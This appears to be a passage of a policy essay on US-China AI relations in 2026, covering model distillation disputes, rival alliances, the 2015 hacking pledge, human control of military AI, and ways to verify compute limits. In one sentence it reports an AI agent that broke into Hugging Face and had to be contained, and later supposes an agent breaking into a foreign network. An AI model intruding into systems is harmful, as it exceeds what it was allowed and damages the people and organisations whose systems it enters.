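A month later the dispute was about copying models through distillation, in which a company puts many questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can gain much of the original's ability with far less computing power. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies allegedly turned to distillation as US chip controls tightened. If so, the controls helped cause this dispute.

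In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model so capable that American technology shares fell. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The White House also threatened sanctions and alleged that the company had improperly used Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*.

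Copying should make racing alone less attractive, and so lower T in the model, because a lead that a rival can copy in a few months is worth less than one that lasts. Washington instead concluded that it had to protect its lead more firmly. Semafor's technology editor doubted this could work, arguing that no government can stop software at the border and that the United States should strengthen its own defenses.

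In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that China's commerce ministry called the proposed sanctions "AI hegemonism". China's national vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Meanwhile, Quartz (2026) reported that Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Yet Xiao points out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face that month. Talk of a race obscures how a rival's progress can sometimes make a country safer.

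### WAICO and Pax Silica

The two countries are also gathering partners. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Quartz counted 29 countries signing on, perhaps China and 28 partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, which had 35 members at the time. Xiao writes that some in Washington saw WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

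Neither grouping limits what its members may build. An effective limit on frontier AI would have to include both China and the United States, but each now has a forum where it can promote its own rules or supply arrangements without the other. The prospect of setting terms for dozens of other countries also makes winning the competition more valuable. Jervis thought that a state with dependable allies could be more relaxed about a rival's strength, so in principle these groupings could make restraint easier, but there is little sign of that so far.

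### Whether restrictions stop the talks

In a September article published shortly before the AI talks in New York, Xiao made the Chinese case against imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Xiao argued that progress requires a minimum of confidence, and that each new measure provokes another in a cycle that could undermine the talks. Xiao also criticized Beijing for not saying publicly what it wanted from the talks.

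The table shows the main American restrictions and threats between the Beijing and Shenzhen summits, and what happened to contacts afterward.

| Date in 2026 | American step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| By 4 June | Move to close "loopholes" in chip controls | China protested; preparations for AI talks continued |
| 12 June | Order on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | By 21 July the two governments planned talks for September |
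| 22 July | Accusation against Moonshot and threat of sanctions | Bessent and He Lifeng held a video call about a week later |
| Late July | Plan to ban Chinese robots and power inverters | The same call; AI talks in New York in September |
| 16 November | Rule on renting chips abroad | Trump and Xi met three days later; no separate AI session announced |

None of these steps openly ended the talks. After the American move in early June, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026), but Beijing kept preparing for the dialogue. The July call was cordial and lasted more than an hour, although a source familiar with it complained that China "has continued to escalate and cause chaos" (Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*). Evidently each government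 saw the other as the one escalating. In September, Chinese state media still described the exchanges in New York as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

These dates may make the talks look more resilient than they were. Trump's courtship of Xi slowed the chip rule that Bessent wanted, so the rule did not put the September talks at risk. CNA reports that Trump also put off even tougher limits, and he told reporters before Shenzhen that "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". Washington may have followed some of Xiao's advice without admitting it.

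The November exchange is the strongest example of a meeting that a restriction may have prevented. But no date had been announced even before the rule came out, and the Nvidia scandal was damaging relations at the same time, so the timing is not enough to show that the rule was to blame.

The record better fits a weaker version of the Chinese argument, that restrictions leave talks with little content. In July Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, predicted in Asia Times that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concession on technology. The September texts largely matched that prediction. Restrictions are not the only possible reason, though, since Trump had his own reasons to oppose AI rules.

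Some Americans argue that a technological lead makes talks possible, as Bessent did in May. McGuire goes further in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, doubting that Beijing would negotiate in good faith on AI safety and arguing that only a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure on export controls" can change its calculations. The idea has some logic, because a country with little hope of winning a race should be more willing to call it off.

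The timing of the talks only partly supports this argument. The United States had a lead in AI and strict chip controls in May 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved almost nothing, and still had them in October 2025, when Trump and Xi set up no channel on AI. Talks revived after Mythos showed American strength, but they continued after Kimi K3 suggested that the lead was shrinking. Mythos also showed a danger to both countries, so fear of hacking may have done more to revive the talks than respect for the American lead.

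A lead can also make an agreement less attractive to the country that is behind, as in the example where R fell to 2. Trump recently suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, terms that a Chinese official would see as keeping China permanently in second place.

The more modest claim that controls and safety talks can coexist has better support. McGuire wants tighter controls but says they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", and MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the two subjects should be kept separate. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models while sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China remained in doubt, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). Rediff reported that after Shenzhen, Bessent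 described the understanding on human control of military AI and told the same broadcaster that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips.

However, McGuire's two positions are in some tension. If Washington tightens controls partly to change Beijing's position on safety, Chinese officials have reason to treat the controls and the talks as a single campaign. Remler expected them to bring up the controls whatever Washington put on the agenda.

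The United States and China have so far cooperated alongside the chip controls only in undemanding ways. Governments can hold a dialogue, plan a communication line and endorse human control of weapons without giving up any capability. McGuire hopes for agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Neither government has accepted such a constraint, so nobody yet knows whether one could survive the next round of chip controls.

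## Promises that neither side can check

If the two governments agreed to limit frontier AI, each would want to know whether the other was complying. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know whether to pause because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which presents a design for monitoring AI data centers, quotes his answer as a reason to work on verification.

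### What it takes to check a promise

Suppose both countries promised not to train any model above a certain size. They would need to agree on what the limit covers, for example whether further training of an existing model counts. A violation would have to leave observable evidence, such as a large number of chips running for months, and someone would need access to that evidence, by satellite or from inside the building. Each government would also need a response that would deter cheating and come soon enough to matter.

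Access is often the hardest of these to agree on, because an inspector who can confirm that a data center complies with the rules may also learn what is being built there. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare for this reason. A government can also turn inspectors away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a refusal as a violation in itself, much as nuclear inspectors presume that a country blocking them has something to hide.

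Without good evidence, each side relies on what it already believed. Satellite photos might show a large unexplained building of a kind that is twice as likely to appear if the other government is cheating as if it is not. An official who had put the chance of cheating at 20% should then raise it to 33%, while a more suspicious colleague who started at 70% should raise it to 82%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same photos, but they still disagree about what to do.

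If inspectors then search the building and find nothing, and an honest government is 50 times as likely as a cheating one to pass such a search, the two estimates fall to about 1% and 9%. The colleagues still disagree, but probably not by enough to wreck an agreement.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi promised that their countries would not steal trade secrets by hacking. That pledge is the fullest test of an unverified promise between the two countries, and a good one because private security companies were already counting the break-ins.

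The dispute became public in early 2013, when the US security company Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to the Chinese army's Unit 61398. The two governments set up a Cyber Working Group that year. In June, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American spying, which made it harder for Washington to lecture Beijing.

On 19 May 2014, US prosecutors charged five officers of the Chinese military's Unit 61398 with hacking. These were the first US charges against state-sponsored hackers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014). China suspended the two countries' cyber working group the same day, citing American "lack of sincerity" (Xinhua, *China suspends cyber working group activities with US to protest cyber theft*, 2014). The group's talks had lasted about a year, according to The Washington Times (2014).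 A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the charges were based on "deliberately fabricated facts" and demanded that Washington withdraw them (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*, 2014).

China often halts talks over an unrelated dispute, such as arms sales to Taiwan. This time the dispute was about hacking, and Beijing closed the only official group for discussing it.

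Washington then turned to threats. In the weeks before Xi's state visit in September 2015, newspapers reported that the US government was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

Nine days later Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. Obama told reporters he had "indicated it has to stop", according to *US and China agree to stop cyber-theft for profit* (2015). Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that he called the agreement a "common understanding" and kept open the threat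 of sanctions.

The pledge met some of the conditions for verification. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's network, so nobody had to inspect anything in China. The sanctions were a credible response. The two governments also created a twice-yearly dialogue between senior officials to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help in dealing with malicious hacking.

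The promise's definition of banned theft was much weaker, because it depended on the thief's purpose. Each government could still spy for its own security, and only theft meant to help companies broke the promise. But a file on navigation technology can help an air force or an aircraft maker, and the victim rarely learns who ends up using it. The word "knowingly" left another gap, because outsiders often could not tell which hackers Beijing directed. Some were soldiers, but others were contractors, criminals or patriotic volunteers.

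### Why the hacking fell

The best-known data come from *Redline Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant. The report covers early 2013 to mid-2016 and 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye identified the groups from clues such as shared tools, working hours and language settings. It counted 262 cases in which a group got into a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States and the rest across 25 other countries.

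The number of active break-ins was above 70 in April 2014 and had fallen by about 90% two years later, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). In about nine months after the pledge, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. A FireEye analyst said the company had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), though the two counts of groups may not measure quite the same thing.

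FireEye could see only its own customers and the victims who hired it, so the totals are a sample. But it sold protection against hackers, so it had no commercial reason to play down the threat. In 2016 it cut its annual revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. It attributed the cut to shorter and smaller jobs cleaning up after attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016).

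The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. Hacking began to fall within weeks of the American indictments and of China's decision to suspend the working group, and it fell while the official channel for discussing it was closed.

Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, attributed the drop in Chinese economic hacking to the embarrassment caused by his company's 2013 report and to the indictments that followed, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. Chinese military reform is another explanation. Xi was bringing scattered hacking units under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to use state computers for private profit. These changes might have reduced the hacking of companies even without pressure from Washington.

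The hackers may also have become better at hiding. One group, for instance, developed new tools after a 2014 report exposed its favorite one. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated". Its falling sales do not prove that break-ins became rarer, because a company that never notices a break-in does not hire anyone to clean up after it.

The pledge may still have helped. The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, just before Xi's visit, although FireEye suspected that the hackers were holding back to avoid embarrassing him. Judging by the timing, American pressure and Chinese reform are the most likely causes of the decline, and the pledge probably confirmed a change already under way.

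After Trump became president, US and Chinese officials said in October 2017 that they would keep carrying out the 2015 promise. But on 20 December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that it said had run since 2006, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the activity violated the promise. China denied the accusation.

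The United States said the men had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which could give them access to many clients at once. If so, the number of break-ins could fall without any drop in the amount of material stolen. The accused also worked with a civilian spy agency rather than the army, which is consistent with some of the hacking having moved rather than stopped.

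The charges came during a tariff war that Washington had justified partly by accusing China of stealing technology. An American official could read the indictment as proof that China had never meant to keep its word, and a Chinese official could read it as another tactic in the trade dispute. FireEye's numbers could not resolve the disagreement because they did not cover the hackers' orders or what happened to the stolen files.

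### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also said that militaries should develop AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, partly explained how the two sides reached this agreement in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). They had not agreed on it at their Woodside summit a year earlier. A reporter noted that China had recently refused to sign a text in Seoul ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. Some participants in unofficial talks say that earlier work by experts helped make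 the agreement possible.

Sullivan worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. This concerned him more than the possibility of someone handing nuclear weapons to a computer, which he did not think was about to happen. He called the statement a place to start, but said the incoming Trump team had given no assurances about honoring it.

Neither government appears to have disowned the statement since, but they have not built on it, and the passages on AI that they published after the September 2026 summit do not repeat it.

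The statement has probably lasted because each country already favored the policy, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. A later president gains nothing by withdrawing, and no leader wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him.

China's refusal in Seoul slightly complicates this argument, because if the policy required Beijing to give up nothing, it could have endorsed the principle there too. It may have objected to other parts of the text, or preferred to agree directly with an American president. Either way, a government can have a policy and still bargain over whether to state it publicly.

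The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems as well, but the White House text doesn't mention those systems. An AI system could therefore read the radar data, report a 95% chance that missiles are on their way and recommend a counterattack, and a president with six minutes left could approve it. This would comply with the statement because a human made the decision, even though nearly everything he knew came from the AI system.

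Outsiders could not tell how much a machine had contributed to a launch decision. States guard few secrets more closely than their nuclear command systems, because an enemy who understood one might be able to disable it. An inspection would therefore create a new danger to check a promise that both sides probably want to keep anyway. The statement may do some good inside each government, where an officer who wanted to automate a launch would have to argue against his own president's words, but it gives the other side little new information.

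### What "human involved" would mean

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 covers much more than the nuclear statement, but it has no agreed text. In 2015, by contrast, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) the day after the summit.

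In a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the understanding in three ways, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover almost everything an armed force does with AI, but the last would cover only the launch of a major operation. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* opens with the narrower promise about major actions, while other outlets led with the broad one.

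Whether a country has kept the understanding can depend on which military decisions it covers. Suppose a Chinese destroyer near Taiwan has set its close-range defense gun to automatic, as navies have been able to do for decades, because a missile can arrive faster than a sailor can react. The gun's computer mistakes an American patrol plane for a missile, and the gun shoots it down. If the understanding requires humans to take part in every military decision, China has broken it, unless switching the gun to automatic counts as taking part. If it covers only major operations, China has kept it, because a two-second burst of fire hardly counts as one, even though the crew's deaths could start a war.

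In the other case, an American commander sends 500 drones to sink any ship trying to land troops on a stretch of coast over the next six hours. This is a major operation and a human launched it, so it satisfies Bessent's last wording. But the drones choose every target themselves, which looks a lot like being autonomous for a major military action. The commander could have an officer approve each target. But if 50 targets arrive each minute, the officer will probably approve whatever the drones suggest.

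An opponent watching the drones could not tell which method the Americans were using, because the drones would look the same and sink the same ships. The difference would be in the software and records, which no armed force would show a rival during a war. A technician might also be able to switch between methods in minutes.

Each military's plans therefore give the other reason for suspicion. On 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). The command is compatible with the understanding if the understanding requires only that a human launch each operation. A Chinese planner who remembers the broader wording may conclude that Washington never meant it.

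A government could at least define the terms for its own forces. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the US military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, deadly AI mistakes would keep happening until a catastrophe forced everyone to reconsider.

### What inspectors could check about frontier models

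A limit on training frontier models would be easier to check than a limit on military software, because training still takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a large building. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to confirm both that known data centers are doing what their owners declare and that nobody has hidden others.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that hidden sites are the weakest point in verification. Satellites can usually find a site that draws 10 megawatts or more, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centers found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site a tenth that size has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping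 container.

The table compares what an outsider could see with what a site could do. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed proposed treaties that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. The times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

| H100 chips | Visibility if nobody hides the site | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
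|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Satellites find it | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Satellites mostly find it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 10 months | 800 years |

A site too small to spot could therefore exceed the strictest limit in a month but would take a lifetime to exceed the loosest. The loose limits are more practical to enforce for now, but they will become less useful as developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

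A government that tried to hide a site could hide it better than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's about 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. With more work, they could probably trace most of the rest, but on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

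After locating a data center, a government still has to learn what it is being used for. Baker and colleagues propose six ways to find out. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Governments could start using these with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to silence its engineers. The other three use equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A determined state could probably get around this equipment until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that the main treaty proposals depend on technology that has not yet been developed to the necessary standard.

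Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip could reveal forbidden training. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering prompts, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program caught at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

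That is impressive for a sensor that needs no access to the model or its data. But Kimpson tested only one chip running a small model, and did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to fool the program. The method also depends on the first recording, and if the operator corrupts it, the program can miss forbidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the chip at the start, which brings back the problem of access.

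Some simpler checks could be ready sooner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that could be in place within about a year to confirm where chips are, who is using them and whether the use is prohibited. They designed these methods for US export controls and suggest that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Chinese officials may find it hard to accept tools built to enforce rules they want Washington to drop.

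Limits on research would be even harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that around half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every group of eight chips in the world. Scher lists 28 possible ways to police research, including resident auditors and asylum for whistleblowers' families, but accepts that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. He still expects a legal ban to deter most researchers, because few would risk prison and many ideas have to work at large scale before they matter.

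Finished models are easier to examine if their developers publish them. American experts can download a Chinese open-weight model and test whether it helps with hacking or biological weapons, and Chinese experts can do the same with American ones. Neither group can test a model that a company in the other country keeps to itself, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 has a similar weakness. If Washington said nothing about an American agent that had broken into a Chinese network, Beijing might never learn whose agent it was.

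Any method for catching cheating has to catch it early. The simple model of repeated restraint assumed that each side would notice cheating within a year, and Gan asks whether that would be soon enough. In his example, both countries pause development while their stocks of chips keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater could catch up with the frozen frontier. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it began two years later.

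As that time shrinks, each side has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. These figures depend on his assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months. He also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not what each side would lose by letting the other's inspectors see its most advanced data centers.

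## Changes of government, legislatures and divided bureaucracies

An agreement can also fail without anyone cheating, because the government that made it loses an election or its own legislature turns against it.

### The American reversal of 2025

Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked it on the day he took office, along with 77 other measures. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists them, gives no reason specific to AI and does not mention China.

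Biden had issued the order without Congress, so Trump could cancel it on his own. The loss later mattered for diplomacy too, because the incident channel Washington proposed to China in September 2026 would depend on American companies reporting to their own government. That government's review of advanced models was voluntary.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center still tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it is also supposed to look for back doors in "adversary" AI systems and ensure American dominance of international standards, according to the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. A Chinese expert who compared testing methods with CAISI would be talking to people whose job includes looking for flaws in Chinese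 models.

The Americans who had led the Geneva talks soon left their posts. Tarun Chhabra became head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). Seth Center had been acting head of the State Department's office for emerging technology, which the department eliminated in July 2025. Another bureau was supposed to absorb the office's work, but most of its experts lost their jobs, according to a source in FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. Staff in a neighboring office who expected to lose their jobs had been handing their work to colleagues, then learned that some of those colleagues were being laid off too. The department said it had kept its mission-critical staff.

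Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the Geneva channel ended mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, instead of institutions that understood frontier models and had authority over them. The testing agency survived under a new name and the envoy's office did not, which partly supports this argument. But a more durable institution would still have needed permission to talk to China, and Sullivan found the incoming team uninterested. The testing agency was also vulnerable to politics. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.

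Presidents can restore executive policy as quickly as they can revoke it. In June 2026 Trump issued his own order on frontier models, which encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. He also restarted talks with China without a vote in Congress, and his successor could end them without one.

### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

Congress has closed a channel of cooperation for much longer than any election has. In the 1990s, American nuclear weapons design laboratories worked with their Chinese counterpart, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, on protecting nuclear material from theft and on ways to verify arms treaties. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos laboratory until 1997, gives a participant's account in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

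The State Department approved the program in July 1994. Officials from six American agencies and White House offices supervised it and limited it to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, although scientists on both sides also wanted to do basic physics together. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

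A House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, was by then investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile program. In October 1998 it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had shown the CIA that China held detailed information about the W88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats reported in May 1999 that Chinese spies had obtained secrets about seven types of warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*. They also said that exchange visits helped China identify American weapons scientists to target.

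The exchanges stopped without Congress having to pass a law against them. Members of Congress and the agencies strongly discouraged contact, and China cut off the American laboratories for several years. Los Alamos had meanwhile fired a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors kept him in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him.

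The spying was real, but nobody has publicly shown that the secrets leaked through the exchanges. The informant came forward in 1995, before the program's first workshops, although Chinese scientists had been visiting the laboratories since the 1970s. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that stolen information had probably sped up parts of China's weapons program, and that China more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to maintain scientific contacts, but Hecker says Washington ignored this advice.

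In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, Di Capua (1999) complained that the committee left out the precautions his own laboratory, Livermore, had taken from the start. He and Hecker were both defending programs they had worked on. But information also flowed from China to the United States. What American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of China's test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*.

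Part of Hecker's own account supports the skeptics. During the week he visited the Chinese academy in October 1994, his hosts, without his knowledge, carried out a test that was a step toward a new generation of warheads.

By 2004 relations had improved, and both laboratories wanted to work together again. The general in charge of China's weapons research, Qian Shaojun, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Cox Report had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists as well, because many people in China now believed that the scientists had stolen their achievements. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons laboratories, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The two countries did cooperate on securing radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but mostly through China's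 civilian institutes. The exchange between weapons laboratories never resumed.

Most of the military channels that China suspended in 2022 reopened within about two years, once the presidents wanted to restore them. The laboratory exchanges did not resume, even though senior officials under George W. Bush favored resuming them and Barack Obama endorsed doing so as a candidate. After the Cox Report, officials who called the exchanges beneficial risked looking naive about spying, and a summit could not remove that risk.

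### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added the clause to a spending bill. Spending laws last a year, but Congress has kept renewing the restriction.

The science office still took part in talks with Chinese officials that May, spending about $3,500. Congress's auditors found that it had broken the law, although the Justice Department had already concluded that the Constitution did not allow Congress to use the budget to stop the president's diplomacy. Congress then cut the office's next budget by about a third. Michael Kratsios, who now runs the office, has warned that the AI dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

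The amendment allows some contact. It does not cover multilateral projects, and later versions allow a bilateral exchange if NASA consults the FBI and certifies to Congress in advance that no sensitive technology will leak. In 2021 NASA and China's space agency exchanged orbital data to keep their spacecraft around Mars from colliding.

Unlike spacecraft orbits, AI incidents cannot be predicted. If Congress wrote a similar clause for the Treasury or the Commerce Department, officials might have to certify a warning weeks before they sent it. A channel for incident warnings would need an exemption to be useful.

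### Leaks and playing for time

Worries about theft have carried over to AI. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that talks with China would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. The danger depends on what the two sides discuss. A company can copy an American model by distillation, which requires access to the model but not participation in talks. But experts who compared detailed methods for testing hacking skills might teach each other something dangerous.

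Other critics think Beijing uses talks to gain time. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes this as a familiar pattern in which China pleads that it is behind and wins concessions that let it catch up. The article's examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its talks with Obama on hacking. The hacking example fits poorly, because the 2015 pledge required no concessions from American companies and Chinese break-ins were already falling.

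Talks gain time for China only if the United States slows down during them. The United States did not slow down in 2026, and it kept adding restrictions between the summits. Critics could answer that the danger is a future deal. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) advises Trump to reject any deal that weakens chip controls, and doubts that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify would restrain China.

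The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) accepts much of this but still favors talks. It argues that they should help each side see what the other fears and what it is doing about it, without a package deal or trust. There is something to learn from such talks, since Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing, found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

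The slow pace of negotiation is a harder problem for supporters of talks. Sullivan offers the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as proof that patient diplomacy works. By his account, that single sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and a laboratory may release several generations of models in that time.

### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control in January. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he has promised Xi. Congress could hold hearings on the AI dialogue or copy the Wolf Amendment. It could also provoke Beijing with bills that don't address the talks, such as the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat that as a red line.

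On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees attacked American companies for using Chinese open-weight models, The Record reported. The chairs called the practice a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They will lose their posts in January, but Blumenthal's remarks show that some Democrats are also suspicious of China.

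A Congress that is stricter about AI at home will not necessarily support cooperation with China. Blumenthal has campaigned for years to license advanced AI, yet he is wary of the dialogue. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that he supports the dialogue. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, is open to it but wants details.

Domestic AI regulation and relations with China still affect each other. A law requiring American companies to report serious incidents would produce information to share through the incident channel, whatever the lawmakers behind it thought of China. Fear of China can also weaken support for rules at home. In September, a Politico reporter asked Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, how the company would approach federal regulation if Democrats won. "You cannot do safety from second place," she said, according to the Los Angeles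 Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

### Who is responsible for AI in each government

Even a president with a supportive Congress has to decide which officials should conduct the talks. The table simplifies Asia Society's map of the bodies involved.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Lab and other institutes, without power over releases |
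| Security | National Security Agency and civilian cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| Regulating AI services | No single regulator | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Industry and planning | Commerce Department | State planning agency; industry ministry |
| Talking to the other side | Treasury, with a small staff; State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |

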